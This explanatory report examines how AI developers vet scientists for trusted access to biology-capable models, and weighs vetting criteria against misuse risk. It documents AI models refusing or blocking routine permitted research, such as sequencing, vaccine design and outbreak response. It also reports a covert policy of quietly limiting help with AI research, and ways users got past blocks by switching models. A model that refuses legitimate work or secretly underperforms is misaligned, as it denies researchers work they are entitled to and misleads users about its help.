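
| Risk level of the tool | Who could have the full model | Who could use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

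The checks are lighter for API access because the developer keeps control of the model and can monitor how people use it. Someone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards and share it with others.

ChatGPT and Claude run on servers that their developers control, so the API column applies to them. Even for a high-risk tool, it lists evidence that many working scientists already have. A reviewer would confirm the applicant's affiliation, for example through an institutional email address, and then check their identity through a call or a government document. The reviewer would also look for signs that the applicant belongs to the scientific community, such as publications or conference talks.

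The hypothetical university virologists described earlier could probably pass these checks, since they have university email addresses, passports and presumably some published papers. The framework doesn't require their university to buy a contract from the developer. But Carter and Butchello describe the checks as guidance, and a company might reasonably want more from people who ask a very capable chatbot about growing viruses.

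They also warn that measures of legitimacy are often biased against newer or poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South. One person they interviewed wanted a human to review applications rather than an automated system, and another wanted free or low-cost access for all legitimate users.

CEPI, a vaccine funder that OpenAI has given access to GPT-Rosalind, also plans tiered access for its own Pandemic Preparedness Engine, which will offer data and biological AI tools. The checks will depend on how much harm someone could do with each resource. CEPI expects the Engine's users to include researchers, public health officials and vaccine manufacturers around the world, a wider group than the US organisations that OpenAI and Anthropic first admitted to their restricted models.

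### Experts who worried that the safeguards were too weak

AI safety analysts focused more on whether the safeguards worked than on who might be exempt from them. One analyst who reviewed OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent judged the protections moderately robust, but doubted that bans would stop people who could open another account. The analyst also questioned why OpenAI had not acted sooner, since it had never explained why o3, despite its high virology score, gave novices no meaningful uplift. The review did not discuss the trusted access program.

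Some scientists, including the geneticist George Church, also urged developers to build safeguards into generative AI tools. Their letter in *Nature Biotechnology*, *A Call for Built-In Biosecurity Safeguards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), suggested watermarks, stronger resistance to jailbreaks, and "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model.

Unlearning would make exemptions harder to offer. A developer can switch off a classifier for an approved virologist, but a model that has lost the relevant knowledge cannot provide it to any user. The developer would have to keep a second model with that knowledge for vetted users and protect it from theft.

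Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had evidence that the existing safeguards let dangerous material through. Dance reported in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, for The New York Times, that Esvelt had shared troubling conversations with chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, though he considered some of the material too dangerous to share. His evidence is compatible with scientists' complaints about over-blocking, because a filter can block a routine protocol and still miss a harmful request in a form it does not recognise.

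### Blocked work on sequencing and vaccines

Most of the known complaints from 2025 come from people who did not give their names. In *Terms of use and Usage policies for scientific protocols*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a laboratory researcher described asking ChatGPT for a sequencing protocol. The researcher listed the laboratory's equipment and wanted to recover as much endogenous DNA (DNA from the organism under study rather than from contaminating microbes) as possible. ChatGPT withheld the answer for safety reasons, and did so again when the researcher shortened the request.

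Other users reported the same problem, and one wrote that they couldn't use the model for 99 per cent of what they needed. Another found that switching from the "thinking" model to the standard one avoided the block. That would fit OpenAI's decision to apply its biology safeguards to the thinking versions of GPT-5.

Sequencing reads DNA and does not involve growing or altering a pathogen, so this looks like either a false positive or a very broad application of OpenAI's rule against step-by-step help. Nobody in the thread mentioned special access. No scientist is known to have publicly described applying for an exemption in 2025, so the programs cannot be judged from the applicants' side.

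In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a more detailed account posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a researcher working on a vaccine for Lassa fever, a viral disease endemic in Nigeria, describes responding to the Nigerian government's call for vaccine designs. The plan was to study the genetic diversity of local strains and choose epitopes, the parts of a virus that the immune system recognises. The laboratory would then display these on the surface of a virus that infects bacteria and test them as a vaccine.

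The researcher asked three chatbots for help with the problem. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of it as sensitive and restricted their help, while DeepSeek, a Chinese model, helped design the epitopes. The researcher supports biosecurity safeguards but asks whether they reduce the risk if people simply switch to a different model.

The effect of ChatGPT's restriction depends on how good the alternative is. If DeepSeek is equally helpful, the restriction delays a vaccine researcher somewhat and would delay an attacker about as much. If DeepSeek is much less capable, the restriction still keeps the best help from both. The epitopes had not yet been tested when the researcher wrote the post, so it does not show which is the case. OpenAI and Anthropic might hesitate over such a request because knowing which parts of a virus the immune system recognises could help someone alter them.

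### The reaction to Fable 5

Scientists objected more loudly in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and sent most biology questions to an older model. One named critic was Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, he wrote on social media: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." He added that for someone working on AI for Alzheimer's disease, the model would become "a bit dumb when it comes to the AI part of it".

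Neyshabur's post seems to combine two grievances. The remark about "the AI part" fits a separate policy of limiting Fable 5's help with AI research without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". The reversal made those limits less secret but did not give biologists fuller answers.

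In response to the wider criticism, Anthropic said that Fable 5 had handled 95 per cent of cases in its tests without rerouting them, and that the company was working to reduce false positives. The figure covers users in every field, so it is a poor measure of how often biologists were rerouted. If professional biologists accounted for 2 per cent of cases and Anthropic rerouted all of them, the overall figure could still be 95 per cent.

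The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* said users also reported that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped partway through a task. One observer joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Anthropic had expected the safeguards to frustrate legitimate users, and they still blocked professional research after its August update.

In a more serious case, Claude's restrictions blocked CDC researchers working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. The article did not specify which Claude model they were using or what they had asked. The case is still a good argument for approving government health agencies in advance, because they would be among the easiest applicants to verify and an outbreak is a bad time to start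 an application.

### Scientists who could not apply to OpenAI

In 2026, when OpenAI's models blocked a biology question, they displayed a notice that eligible researchers could apply for trusted access. Users complained that many of the researchers who saw this notice were not eligible.

A scientist started the thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* after leaving Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to work overnight before a deadline and finding that it had stopped. The scientist, who had reported a similar problem about a year earlier, argued that the restrictions would further disadvantage researchers in Brazil and other countries where equipment and funding are scarce. Other users described being blocked during diabetes research and while proofreading a finished manuscript.

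The virologist in Taiwan gave the most specific example, a question about whether the acidity inside cells changes while an enterovirus multiplies in them. Answering it means explaining how infected cells behave, not providing a method, so the answer appears to belong in the low-risk class that OpenAI allows everyone to see. The virologist suspected that the filter was reacting to the words "virus" and "replication". An outsider cannot confirm that, but if the account is accurate, the virologist needed a better classifier rather than an exemption.

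In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, another user, csernab, reported being blocked when debugging code, searching for papers and summarising results, especially since the release of GPT-5.6. csernab believed that trusted access was available only in the United States or was difficult for individuals to get. It is difficult for individuals to get, but the published terms for OpenAI's ordinary models don't limit it to the United States. GPT-Rosalind was limited to US customers until September 2026, which may explain the confusion.

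OpenAI offers biologists some help without applying for trusted access. On a help page about blocked requests, it advises them to focus on safety, prevention or analysis and to omit procedural details they do not need, though it acknowledges that rewording does not change whether a request is allowed. Users can also report repeated blocks of clearly harmless requests to its support team, with the exact message and time. This could help the virologist with the question about acidity, but a scientist who needs the procedural details would still need trusted access.

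### Opaque criteria

Carter and Butchello ask providers for "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied criteria". OpenAI and Anthropic did not meet that standard in 2025, because neither explained what evidence would be sufficient to qualify for access.

The risk of helping impostors justifies keeping some of the scoring private, but not the kinds of evidence a company accepts. An impostor who knows a reviewer will call the university still has to find someone there who will vouch for them. Companies that make DNA already ask for strong evidence when an order resembles part of a pathogen. According to Carter and Butchello, they often request documents proving the institution is legitimate and a signed approval from its biosafety officer.

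The published terms therefore support this criticism for 2025. OpenAI's more specific application forms of 2026 answer much of it.

### An advantage for existing customers

OpenAI favoured existing customers in 2025 by requiring a service agreement and an account representative. Anthropic's requirement for an established relationship had a similar effect.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026), a proposal for controlling access to biological design tools, gives a good reason for requiring researchers to belong to an institution. Universities and companies already check researchers when they hire them, train them and review their experiments. They can judge a scientist's qualifications better than an AI company can, and they have something to lose if the scientist misuses a tool.

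However, a developer could require an institution to vouch for a scientist without requiring it to be a customer. The virologist in Taiwan and the American doctoral student on OpenAI's forum were both affiliated with universities, but neither had the right kind of contract. Under the proposal by Feldman and colleagues, the university would confirm a scientist's identity and planned work, and the developer would decide whether to trust the university. An institution could also sponsor an independent researcher and take responsibility for that person's conduct.

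The doctoral student suggested that OpenAI vet individuals itself, using a background check, academic transcripts, grant numbers and publications. This would help people whose universities are slow or unwilling to act. But it would give OpenAI many more applications to review, and nobody at a university would have agreed to supervise the approved account.

OpenAI widened eligibility in 2026 by accepting applications from organisations without an existing contract, but its liability terms still suit a large drug company better than a small university laboratory.

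### Companies vetting their own customers

Developers decide who gets an exemption, and they earn money from the customers they approve. Perrigo had pointed out in May 2025 that Anthropic's safety policy as a whole was voluntary and that the company judged its own compliance.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on five cases in which scientists had used Claude for potentially dangerous research. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Céline Gounder (2026) stressed that the company had blocked the conversations voluntarily and that there were no legal guardrails against such use.

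Harvard's Belfer Center recommends that the government license private auditors to enforce biosecurity safeguards in the most capable models, using safety goals the government sets. These auditors could test whether a developer's vetting catches false applicants. The center also warns that excessive regulation could slow biomedical research.

Feldman and colleagues would divide the work differently. Their model is the "know your customer" rules that require banks to identify their clients and watch for suspicious payments. It has three tiers:

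1. A research institution confirms the scientist's identity, role and intended use. The developer checks the institution and refuses anyone on government lists of sanctioned people and organisations.
2. Software screens what the tool produces for similarities to known pathogens or harmful functions, and staff review anything that does not fit the scientist's stated purpose.
3. The developer looks for suspicious patterns over time, and a person decides whether to suspend the account.

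Developers would also share a list of people and institutions that had lost access, so that someone banned by one company could not move to another. A mistaken ban could then cut an innocent scientist off from every developer's models, which makes human review before a ban especially important.

The companies' best reply is that only they can see how customers use their models. Feldman and colleagues accept this and leave the monitoring to them, but it does not explain why a company alone should decide who gets access. OpenAI's terms support the criticism because they let the company suspend or end access at its sole discretion. Anthropic worked with the US government on its 2026 program, though the extent of the government's involvement is unclear.

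### Whether the risk is overstated

Some experts thought developers exaggerated how much a chatbot could help a would-be attacker. In Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense specialist at George Mason University, said that producing biological weapons was "very complex, very complicated", whatever information AI could provide. Experts from OpenAI, RAND and other institutions agreed that language models at the time did not increase the risk, though others expected better models to do so.

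By July 2025 OpenAI believed that models offered more than a search could. Boaz Barak, a member of its technical staff, replied to sceptics that in 2024 models may have offered only what people could find through a search, but that this was "definitely not true today". Nolan also reported his argument that the materials for biological weapons are easier to get than those for nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. He thought a ChatGPT agent without safeguards could supply some of the missing knowledge.

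Barak's reply answers only part of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection. A model can explain a technique without giving the user the practical skill to do it, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of a novice succeeding. The sceptics' position became harder to defend in 2026, when Anthropic found in tests that Fable 5 could give an attacker significant uplift.

In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), published before Fable 5, Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that her concern was not off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. She was discussing a framework for controlling sensitive biological data, which outsiders could use to train specialised models without the usual safeguards, and said that legitimate researchers should have access. Her comments suggest that restricting chatbots leaves another important route open, though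 they do not show that chatbots are harmless.

The terms of the access programmes cannot settle this dispute. If the sceptics are right, the restrictions are too broad and most researchers should not need an exemption, but if the developers are right, the quality of the vetting matters a great deal.

### Misuse of an approved account

An approved scientist, or someone who has stolen that scientist's login, could use an exemption to cause harm. Anthropic considered this unlikely in 2025, and OpenAI's 2026 terms require customers to help prevent it. But neither company has published evidence of how often its checks would catch a dishonest customer.

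Scientists with an ordinary professional purpose can also ask for dangerous help. In one of the five cases Anthropic reported, a researcher asked Claude to help draft a grant proposal for work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reported that the project would have made the virus more transmissible and more dangerous, though such research can also help with vaccines. Anthropic blocked the request and later found that the researchers were using a platform that automatically sent rejected prompts to another AI model.

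Confirming that these researchers worked at a real laboratory would not have shown whether Claude should help them. A developer also has to judge the project, as Anthropic began to do in November 2025, and check that the customer keeps to it. Even then, an attacker who claimed from the start to be developing a flu vaccine, and asked only questions that fit that claim, would be hard to catch.
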